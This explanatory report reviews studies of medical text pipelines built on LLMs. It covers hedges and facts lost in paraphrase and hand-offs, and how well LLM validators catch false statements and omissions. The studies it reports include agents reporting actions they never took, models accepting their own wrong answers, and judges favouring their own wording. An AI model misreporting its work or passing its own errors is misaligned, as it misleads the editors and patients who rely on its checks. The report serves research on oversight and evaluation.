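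Rewriting can also turn a possibility into a fact. In one example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a radiology report listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and a small model's paraphrase gave it as the cause. The researchers had models paraphrase 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained words such as "suggests". Another model, whose judgments they had compared with those of 129 people, decided whether each paraphrase sounded more certain than the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Larger models were only slightly better on the first paraphrase, at 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.2% for GPT-5.4.

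When the models rewrote whole reports, they changed the certainty of only 2–5% of sentences, in either direction, but a pipeline that drafts, simplifies and summarises could drop a hedge at any stage. The overstated claim about vitamin D and pre-eclampsia could arise this way, even if no single stage changes much. Telling models to preserve the meaning and certainty of scientific sentences, and to add nothing unsupported, only reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%.

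The amount of text handed over at once also matters. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) examined notes of more than 2,000 words. In the worst case, rephrasing a whole note kept 31% of its facts, while rephrasing it in chunks kept 79%. With chunking, the share of statements in the new text that were correct fell from 90% to 87%. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* found a similar pattern. Medical experts agreed that the simplified text was complete in 78% of ratings when the model worked on the whole document and in 92% when it worked on one segment at a time. Agreement that the text was correct fell from 85% to 80%. With 60 ratings for each method, these differences could be due to chance. Still, both studies support working in short sections, the precaution suggested by the Onkopedia results, as long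 as someone also checks for added errors.

A publisher can avoid some of the loss by not summarising summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with games whose rules the AI agents had to discover. Eight agents played in turn, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. They learned less than a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything. When each agent wrote its note from the full record of earlier games instead of from the last note, the chain recovered 70–82% of this shortfall in the games where it was largest. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the notes then contained 47% of the rules, up from 24%. Medical articles differ from games, but the result suggests that a model should write the summary box from the full article and its sources, not from a version that another model has already shortened.

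### Carrying sources across hand-offs

Handing over a structured record instead of prose alone can keep facts checkable. The evidence on this is mixed. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tested general rather than medical tasks. With the same access to sources, GPT-5.4 scored 3.04 points higher when it took over a task from a structured record than from a prose summary.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested 11 small open-weight models, which converted patients' stories into either a fixed form or a short clinical description and then answered an exam question from the result. Average accuracy was 53.1% with the form and 60.2% with the description. The form had no dedicated field for details such as home remedies or exposures. The descriptions kept more facts but also contained plausible details that the models had invented. When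 the models received the original story together with the form, accuracy was 58.3%, so most of the harm came from discarding the story. A pipeline can likewise keep the original passage beside the extracted facts.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested what happens when each claim is passed on with its source, its evidence, a label showing whether the evidence supports it, and a history of the stages it has passed through. They sent short general claims through five stages, and at each stage a small model had to summarise the claim for the next. None of the claims had enough evidence to confirm or refute it.

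| | Text only | With source record |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning after five stages, one model throughout | 62.67% | 96.95% |
| Same meaning after five stages, five different models | 31.33% | 95.73% |

The models also added far fewer unsupported details when they had the record. The test was easier than medical editing, because a model could succeed by copying a single sentence, while an article for patients has to reword its source. The framework also does not verify anything, so it preserves a false claim just as well as a true one, provided that the label is passed on with it.

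The models did not always copy the record correctly. In the mixed pipeline, Mistral 7B returned a complete record for only 64.6% of claims. This is a good reason to store the sources in ordinary software and have the models refer to them by a short identifier.

In the dose example, the software would store the extracted figure as claim 1, with the guideline's name, version and exact sentence. The calculated dose would refer to claim 1 and the child's weight, the advice would refer to the calculated dose and the tablet's strength, and the summary would refer to the advice. A reviewer who doubted the sentence about adult tablets could follow these references back and find that the guideline gives 10 mg, while the pipeline recorded 15 mg. After correcting claim 1, the reviewer could also find every sentence that depends on it. The software could also reveal some omissions by listing the claims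 that no sentence in the final article uses.

A simpler version is already in use in cancer care. The system in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) now attaches the underlying patient data to each AI-written summary so that clinicians can compare the two. Clinicians no longer have to search for the data, but the system does not link each sentence to the data behind it.

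Even a link from each sentence to its source can mislead once the wording changes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, notes that matching text or confirming that a citation is present is not enough after a model has paraphrased or combined its sources. Reliably tracking single claims through long pipelines remains unsolved. In the example, the sentence about adult tablets could cite the right guideline, and only checking the guideline's content would reveal that it recommends a smaller dose.

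## What a validating model catches and misses

In tests so far, validators have caught many false statements but few omissions. They caught more of the false statements when they had the source to compare with.

### Validator designs

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used validators for medical tasks. In many, the validator judged one text against a rubric, as in Flo Health's trial system. This doesn't take much compute, but a score without an explanation gives an editor little to act on.

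In a comparison design, the validator reads two texts and picks the better one. This helps to choose between drafts, but the better draft may still be unfit to publish. Validators can also favour the first or the longer text, so developers need to randomise the order and control the length.

A panel combines the verdicts of several models, or of one model asked several times, by voting or averaging. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026), a set of medical tests, paired GPT-5 mini with a model from another company for most of its open-ended tasks so that the scores would not depend on one model's biases.

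In a fact-by-fact design, the validating model answers a closed question about each fact. It finds false statements by checking each fact in the draft against the source, and it finds omissions by checking whether each fact in the source appears in the draft.

### Ranking a pair and flagging a single text

Researchers often test validators by planting an error in a correct text and comparing the validator's scores for the two versions. One measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the flawed text gets the lower score, with each tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect validator scores 1.

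A publisher's validator has to judge a single draft without a correct version to compare it with. Suppose a validator gives the vitamin D article 8.2 out of 10 when it is complete and 8.0 when the warning about cod liver oil is missing. It has ranked the two versions correctly, but if good articles score anywhere from 7 to 9, any threshold that catches the flawed version will also flag many good articles.

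The figures that matter for a pipeline are the validator's detection rate and its false alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of flawed texts that the validator flags (100% minus the false acceptance rate). Neither rate is informative alone; for example, a validator that flags every text detects every flawed one.

### False statements without a source

MEDEC is a public set of 3,848 clinical texts, some adapted from exam questions and others taken from real hospital notes. Each is either correct or contains one error that an annotator planted by hand, such as a wrong diagnosis or medicine. The texts have no source document to check them against.

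Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, tested models on the 925 texts in MEDEC's test set. Because 51% of these texts contain an error, flagging every text would give 51% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 54.7% of the texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 65.8%, GPT-5 on 66.9% and Grok 4 on 67.4%. Two doctors who had reviewed part of the set for the original MEDEC study scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

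Myles and colleagues then used GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on training examples, has a model analyze the mistakes, and rewrites the prompt. With the new prompt, GPT-5 reached 78.5%. Its score on the hospital notes rose from 57.6% to 72.9%, although the training examples were all exam-style texts.

Overall accuracy can hide large differences in how models behave. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, ran nine models on MEDEC, adding the ten most similar training texts to each prompt. The table shows results for two of the models. Rates marked "about" were calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and its detection rates by error type.

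| | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 74.1% | 72.9% |
| Flawed texts flagged | about 95% | about 67% |
| Correct texts flagged | about 48% | 21% |

GPT-5 would let few of these errors through but would send almost half of the correct texts back for checking. GPT-4.1 would pass a third of the flawed texts. It flagged 61% of patient management errors, its lowest rate, and 83% of treatment errors, its highest. The models had particular trouble with errors that a reader could see only by connecting several sentences.

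All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

### Missing facts

MEDEC contains no omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built a test for them from simulated and scripted medical consultations. They first considered using clinicians' notes as the answer key, but all 98 they audited differed materially from the matching transcripts. Instead, a model listed the facts in each transcript, other model calls audited the list, and the team repaired the notes to match it.

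The researchers then made 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and a copy containing one planted error. They used 495 for the main evaluation. In 293 of these, the copy lacked a fact, and in 202 it had an added or altered one. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact was still stated elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

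The researchers used a GPT model as the validator in eight designs, one for each combination of three choices. They asked the model either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. The model answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked once, or asked eight times and combined the answers.

Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. On single notes, the design with the best paired discrimination on omissions flagged only 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones. Two designs that used a yes-or-no question about completeness flagged 40–42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete notes.

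The usual remedies made little difference. Asking eight times instead of once raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.036 on average. Asking about completeness as well as accuracy raised both detection and false alarms. Explicitly telling a validator to report omissions helped somewhat, raising its detection rate from 13.1% to 25.6% with no increase in false alarms, but the validator was already flagging 12.1% of complete notes.

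Prompt optimization with GEPA had improved GPT-5's results on MEDEC, but it did not improve results on the held-out consultations. This is probably because a better prompt can describe which false statements to look for, but a missing fact leaves no sentence to check.

The result depends partly on the model and its settings. The GPT model had to answer without reasoning beforehand. When it could reason at length, paired discrimination for one plain prompt rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on the held-back notes. A Gemini model, which could not run without reasoning, detected about 20% of omissions with one of the eight designs, at false alarm rates of 1–4%. Publishers that use current reasoning models might therefore see better results than the eight designs suggest, although Gemini too was much better at detecting added or altered facts than omissions.

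### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by splitting the question "Is anything missing?" into smaller ones. In their fact-by-fact pipeline, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The validator then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

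The other method uses one long prompt, which GEPA wrote during an early search. Its instructions are to list the transcript's facts and check each one before giving a score. The prompt performed poorly at first because the model had no room to work through these steps. Once the model was allowed to reason, the prompt became the best detector in the study. The figures below use the majority result of three runs for the single prompt and the result of one run for the pipeline.

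| | Fact-by-fact pipeline | Single long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Having a list of facts explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary validator the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

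Averaging the verdicts on individual facts makes omissions harder to catch, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%.

Even the better method missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. It caught only four of the 57 cases in which a fact was missing from its main place but restated elsewhere, and the pipeline caught none. A comparable fault in an article would be a warning that appears in the background section but not in the advice on what to take.

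The pipeline also needs a separate check for false statements. Its coverage score, the average described above, had a paired discrimination of only 0.66 on added or altered facts, because adding a false sentence doesn't remove anything from the list. The single prompt had a paired discrimination of 0.98 on the same kinds of errors.

A publisher could improve on this method by having an editor approve the list of essential facts before drafting begins. The publisher could reuse that list for every later version of the article until the guideline changed. Fox and colleagues did not test this.

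The study's authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Fox's address is at Composo, which McKay's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications* describes as a London start-up that sells a platform for evaluating AI applications. EWOR's *Composo*, an investor's online profile of the company, names Fox as a founder and promotes the company's technology as an alternative to unreliable LLM judges. ZenML's *Building Continuous Evaluation Systems for AI Medical Scribes* (2026) describes Composo's work on scribes, which draft notes from consultations. Composo could therefore benefit from evidence that ordinary validators fail or that a more elaborate system works.

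The paper discloses this interest, and the team has released the note pairs, prompts and verdicts for others to test. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary validator disagreed, without knowing which had given each verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. However, that physician was one of the authors, and no outside clinician has reviewed the validators' verdicts.

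### Unsafe clinical actions

An independent study from November 2026, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), shows how much a validator depends on the evidence it receives. It used a simulated health record system in which AI agents look up results and order medicines and tests. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs, made 416 faulty copies with one planted error each, and had six open-weight models judge the runs.

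Ghafouri's main measure is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct counterparts flagged. Here 0 means no ability to tell them apart and 1 is perfect. (The paper also calls this paired discrimination, but the scale differs from the one that Fox and colleagues use.)

Validators given only the task and the agent's final answer scored about 0 and flagged more than half of the correct runs. Giving them the agent's actions helped, and adding the record system's responses raised the score by another 0.39 and cut false alarms from 39% to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning brought no overall gain and lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18. By analogy, an article validator should receive the guideline passage but not the generator's explanation of why the draft is right.

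The next table gives detection rates when the validators saw everything, including the agent's reasoning. The last column is for a program that applied fixed rules to the full health record.

| Planted error | Average validator | Majority of six | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% | 30% |
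| Wrong code for a test, medicine or referral | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Action reported but not taken | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Order that conflicts with a test result | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| All errors | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The 95% for skipped laboratory checks seems to contradict the finding on omissions, but the validators also flagged at least 21% of the correct counterparts, since their score for skipped checks was at most 0.74. These runs are also short, and an order for potassium suggests which test should come before it, whereas a long article contains no such clue to a missing warning.

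Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from validators that had passed a run. In nine, the validator noted that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. A pipeline could avoid some of these misses by asking the validator whether each number matches the source, instead of whether the whole text is safe.

A majority vote of the six validators scored 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single model. The gain was small because the validators tended to miss the same errors. On misreported values, the majority vote did worse than the average validator. If only two of the six validators notice an error, a majority vote discards their flags. Combining the majority's flags with those of the rule-based program worked much better and caught 97% of the planted errors, because the program was good at catching several errors that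 the models missed.

### Does medical training help?

Ghafouri's validators included Gemma 3 27B, a general model from Google, and MedGemma 27B, its medically trained counterpart. MedGemma scored 0.73 and Gemma 0.81. MedGemma also missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five validators missed none. This is a warning sign, but nine cases are too few to give a reliable error rate.

Other evidence favours medical training. Warner and colleagues found that medically trained models beat comparable general ones on their medical tests, although those tests covered answering questions and similar tasks, not checking someone else's text. In a different test of validators, MedGemma did slightly better than Gemma at assigning medical texts to one of four risk levels. Medical knowledge alone evidently doesn't make a model a good validator for every task, so a publisher should test candidates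 on its own kind of text.

The risk-level test comes from Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*. Their method, MedVAL, trains a model specifically to be a validator, without needing doctors to label the training data. GPT-4o writes a faithful version of a medical text and a version with errors of a requested severity, δ. It then acts as a validator and estimates the severity of the errors in each version, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (dangerous). If *c* is its estimate for the faithful version and *e* its estimate for the other, the pair's consistency score is:

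1 − [*c*² + (*e* − δ)² + (*e* − *c* − δ)²] / 6

MedVAL keeps pairs that score at least 0.9, which allows the validator's estimate to be off by one risk level. For example, suppose the requested severity is 0.67 and the validator rates the faithful version 0. If it rates the other version 0.33, the pair scores 0.96 and is kept. If it rates that version 0 as well, the pair scores 0.85 and is discarded. The filter kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples for training.

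To test the results, 12 physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks, including radiology findings rewritten for patients and answers to questions about medicines. The table shows how well four of the models separated safe from unsafe outputs before and after training.

| Model | Unsafe texts passed | Safe texts flagged | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4% → 8.1% | 4.0% → 44.0% | 47.4% → 76.0% |
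| Qwen3 4B | 14.2% → 16.1% | 35.7% → 24.8% | 76.2% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.6% → 15.2% | 19.3% → 16.9% | 79.4% → 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% → 20.8% | 13.9% → 9.4% | 84.6% → 84.3% |

The smallest model passed nearly every text before training. Its accuracy improved the most, but after training it flagged 44% of the safe texts. GPT-4o did not improve overall. It raised fewer false alarms but passed more unsafe texts, which is probably worse for a medical publisher. Training did make it better at assigning the four risk levels, raising its F1 score, which balances missed and mistaken classifications, from 54.5% to 58.7%. Its accuracy on MEDEC rose from 58.0% to 63.3%.

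MedVAL is therefore most useful for a publisher that wants to run a small model on its own computers. All the models here are old by December 2026 standards, and the results don't show whether a current model would gain from the same training.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

When errors are rare, most of a validator's warnings can be wrong. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the best validator's warnings would be right if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% would be right if 5% were faulty.

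If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of texts with an error, the share of warnings that are right is:

*dp* / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The best validator, Gemma 3 27B, had a detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 3% (rounded in the paper). Five false alarms in the 193 correct runs, or 2.6%, would match both of Ghafouri's results. The calculation for 10,000 runs follows.

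| | 1% faulty | 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 100 | 500 |
| Faulty runs flagged (85%) | 85 | 425 |
| Correct runs | 9,900 | 9,500 |
| Correct runs flagged (2.6%) | 256 | 246 |
| Warnings that are right | 85 of 341 (25%) | 425 of 671 (63%) |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the columns, but five times as many faulty runs give five times as many correct warnings.

Test sets with many errors can make a validator look more useful than it would be in practice. In Ahmed and colleagues' test on MEDEC, where half the texts contain an error, about 68% of GPT-5's warnings were right. If only 5% of texts contained an error and the model's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 9% of its warnings would be right.

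The same calculation helps in choosing between the two omission detectors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles lack an important fact and the rates from the consultation notes still apply. The fact-by-fact pipeline would produce about 25 correct warnings and 24 false ones, while the single prompt would produce about 37 correct and 56 false. The single prompt finds more omissions, but a smaller share of its warnings are correct, and each takes longer to check because it doesn't name the missing fact.

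The chance that a passed output is still faulty also depends on the validator. In Ghafouri's example, where 1% of runs are faulty, only about 0.16% of the runs that passed would be faulty. Of the articles that passed the omission pipeline, almost 8% would still lack an important fact, compared with 10% before the check. An editor should therefore not treat a pass from that pipeline as evidence that an article is complete.

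### Planted and natural errors

Most of these results come from planted errors, which let researchers know exactly what the validator should find. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Ghafouri's wrong doses were all ten times too high or too low, whereas natural errors can be much smaller, as when an AI scribe recorded a 145 mg medicine as 160 mg. Annotators also usually change only one detail, so the surrounding sentences may contradict the error. A generator that makes a mistake early on may write later sentences that agree with it.

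The score also depends on who creates the errors. The design that scored 0.94 on the false statements Fox and colleagues planted scored only 0.83 on MEDEC, where other annotators created the errors and there is no source document.

Fox and colleagues also tried their methods on 261 notes that three commercial scribes had written. An earlier check had verified an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174.

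| | Planted omissions: detected | Planted omissions: false alarms | Scribe notes: detected | Scribe notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection rose because the scribes' notes lacked more facts. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts per note as absent, compared with 1.1 in the planted set. False alarms rose too, although some may have been real omissions that the earlier check had missed or classed as unimportant. After the researchers lowered the single prompt's threshold to suit the new notes, the prompt detected 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. A publisher would likewise have to set the threshold on its own articles, using a sample that people had checked carefully.

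MedVAL's test comes closer to natural conditions. GPT-4o or another model was told to write outputs at four levels of accuracy, but the models often strayed from the instructions and added other mistakes. The physicians graded whatever errors they found. The Onkopedia audit covered only natural errors but reported no detection rate.

Planted errors also differ from those in a real draft because they come from an annotator or a program rather than the generator. If the validator learned the same false fact as the generator in training, it may miss that error even when it would flag an arbitrary one.

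## Why the generator and the validator miss the same errors

A shared miss is an error that the generator makes and the validator does not detect. It has at least four possible causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

Suppose the draft on vitamin D recommends 10 milligrams a day instead of 10 micrograms.

| Cause | Why the validator passes the dose | What would remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
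| Shared gaps | Both models learned the wrong unit, or neither learned the right one | Evidence from outside both models |
| Preference for its own wording | The sentence reads as the validator would have written it | A validator that writes differently, probably from another company |
| Anchoring | The validator starts from the dose in the draft and looks for reasons to agree | Having the validator find the dose before it sees the draft |
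| The same faulty source | Both models read a leaflet with the misprint "10 mg" | A second source that does not derive from the first |

### How often models accept their own errors

The most detailed measurements come from questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models, three of them trained for medicine, on five public datasets. Each model answered a question about an image. In a new conversation, the researchers then gave the same model the image, the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was correct.

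On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and nearly half of their verdicts were mistaken. In 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

To test whether these figures only reflected general leniency, the researchers had each model judge the wrong answers of all six with the source hidden, which produced 122,364 judgments. After they adjusted for how lenient each validator was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when it was the validator's own. A validator that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own. MedGemma had the highest ratio and Lingshu, also a medical model, the lowest.

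Models' tendency to favour their own answers, right or wrong, explains part of the result, but probably not all of it. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own answers in both groups, but by 7.1 percentage points more when the answers were wrong. Much of that difference came from one model, Gemma 4, and two others showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

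### Shared gaps in knowledge

The models missed errors mainly because they could not read the image correctly, rather than because they had seen the proposed answer. Jin and colleagues had them answer the questions again with that answer hidden. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new one was the same or compatible with it. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, the new attempt was right only 8.3% of the time.

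Text questions show the same pattern. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had small models answer each medical exam question eight times. On one widely used set, all eight answers agreed from the start for 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A pipeline that treats agreement between repeated runs as a sign of accuracy would pass all of these errors.

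Different models often share gaps too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random picks.

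Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on more of their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This matters for publishers, who would normally choose two of the best models available. The study covers models from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show how much the errors of the leading models of December 2026 overlap.

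*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement among 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

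Two models can choose the same wrong option without having learned the same falsehood, because exam writers choose wrong options that look tempting. A free-form draft allows more kinds of error than a list of options, so the models' errors could overlap less. Proniakin and colleagues turned medical conversations into test questions, and all 12 models failed on only a few of the questions.

Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku follows the rules, even if they could not have solved it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of non-medical tasks and found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic. For factual questions, a model needs essentially the same knowledge to check an answer as to give one. Most statements in a medical article are factual, so a validator working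 from memory has little advantage over the generator.

Outside evidence can supply the missing knowledge, but it doesn't always change the verdict. Wang and colleagues retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and had the model answer again. This overturned a larger share of the wrong answers (14.0–26.5%, depending on the test) than of the right ones (3.3–5.5%), but most of the wrong answers didn't change.

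### Preference for the model's own wording

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference in eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which.

A model may rank its own answer first because the answer is the best. The researchers therefore compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that answer. If the others placed an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it placed it third, the bias was one position.

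All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Answer quality did not explain the bias. The two Qwen models wrote the lowest-ranked answers but still ranked their own higher than the other models did.

Hiding the authors' names and dropping the scoring criteria both made little difference to the bias. On a subset of 200 questions, the average bias was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Without the scoring criteria, the bias was 1.26 positions on 100 questions. The models were presumably responding to something in the text, such as its style, layout or way of presenting an argument.

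A model can rank its own answers too high and still give them low scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions too high, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other models did. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher. A validator that passes any draft above a fixed score could therefore be stricter or more lenient with its own text. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the paper appeared, so in some cases a model may have been right to prefer its own.

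One likely reason for the preference is that a model's own style is easy for it to predict. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four older families of open-weight models, where no model judged its own text. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. Text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judge, measured by the average probability the judge assigned to each piece of a word. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that judges favor familiar wording.

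The study also shows that favouritism is easy to mismeasure. When the researchers simply compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. When they compared different judges on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 points. If a validator passes most drafts from its own model family, a publisher should therefore check whether those drafts are simply better.

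### Anchoring on the proposed answer

Anchoring occurs when a proposed answer biases the judgment in its favour, whoever wrote it. Jin and colleagues found an example in Phi-4, one of their six models. For 255 questions on which the model had accepted one answer, they proposed a different one. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 73.3% of cases. The two answers were "yes" and "no" for 68 of the questions, and it accepted both for 63 of these.

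The effect can be stronger when the error appears in the model's own reply. In Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, the same error appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continued. The errors were in tasks ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. If *u* is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite an error in the user's message, and *m* the share when the error is in its own reply, the blind spot is:

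1 − *m* / *u*

Fourteen open-weight models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5% for errors in their own replies. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from only 28.4% of the same errors in its own reply. The models could usually recognise the errors, but often carried on as if the text were correct.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data, since ordinary example conversations contain almost no cases of a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Models trained to reason at length see many more such cases. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training one of the models on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced it by 76.0%. All the models tested are old by December 2026 standards, including Claude Sonnet 4, which had a blind spot of 41.4%.

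A pipeline can easily apply this remedy by opening a new conversation and presenting the draft as someone else's text. Most validators already work this way. Those in Jin's study did, and they still accepted 71.0% of their own errors. Tsui's results help explain why. Models caught only 4.3–10.8% of the errors they had made naturally when these were presented as someone else's. Such errors may come from gaps in a model's knowledge that a new conversation cannot fill, whereas the model often has the information needed to recognize a planted error.

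Anchoring does more harm when a pipeline uses the verdict to revise the draft. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model answered, checked its answer, and received its own verdict and explanation before trying again. Depending on the dataset, 66.9–96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and the validator had approved them, while only 1.5–5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so some right answers must have become wrong. Flo Health's system also reprocesses drafts automatically after validation, but it uses separate validators and sources, so its results could be much better.

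### The same faulty source

A validator cannot detect an error that makes no difference to what it reads. Ghafouri states the general rule that if the correct and faulty versions look identical to a validator, it will flag both equally often, however capable it is. For example, an AI agent that skips a laboratory test can still give the same final answer. In that study, the original automatic grader for the tasks did not check for skipped tests and accepted all 38 runs that had one.

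A validator that checks a draft against its source will pass a dose that was already wrong in the source, because the two agree. A better model, or a panel of ten models, would give the same result. A model that learned the correct dose in training might flag the error, but not if its prompt limits it to judging whether the draft agrees with the source.

None of the experiments above measures how often this happens in practice. Unlike the other causes, it requires giving the validator a different document rather than changing the prompt or model. A second leaflet doesn't help if its dose was copied from the first. The publisher can also check each source before adding it to the collection, so that one correction protects every later article.

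### How MirageCheck works

Jin and colleagues based their remedy, MirageCheck, on the idea that a validator should answer a small factual question instead of judging the whole answer again. They first tested whether more information would be enough. The models had to judge statements about whether a region in a scan lay left or right, or above or below the middle. They were correct in 48.3% of attempts with no extra facts, 57.3% with the coordinate that settled the question, and 44.3% with an equally accurate but irrelevant coordinate.

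MirageCheck applies to answers the validator has already accepted. The same model does all the steps in separate conversations. The last column below shows how the method might work on text, but the researchers did not test this.

| Step | What the model sees | What it produces | Possible use on the vitamin D draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival answer | The image and question | Its own answer | "10 micrograms" |
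| Contrast | Both answers, but no image | A neutral question that separates them | "In which unit does the guideline give the dose?" |
| Measure | The image and the neutral question, but neither answer | A written observation | "Micrograms" |
| Bind | The observation and both answers, in random order | The answer that the observation supports | "10 micrograms", so the draft loses its approval |

The rival answer only helps to find the detail worth checking and does not count as a vote against the original. Hiding both answers at the Measure step limits anchoring. In a separate test, revealing them raised false acceptance by 3.0 points.

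The next table compares MirageCheck with an ordinary self-check and with the strongest alternative the researchers tried, in which the model describes the image before seeing the proposed answer. The figures are averages of the per-model results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Ordinary self-check | Describe the image first | MirageCheck |
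|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 71.0% | 59.4% | 44.8% |
| Right answers rejected | 18.6% | 26.0% | 35.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.2% | 57.3% | 59.8% |

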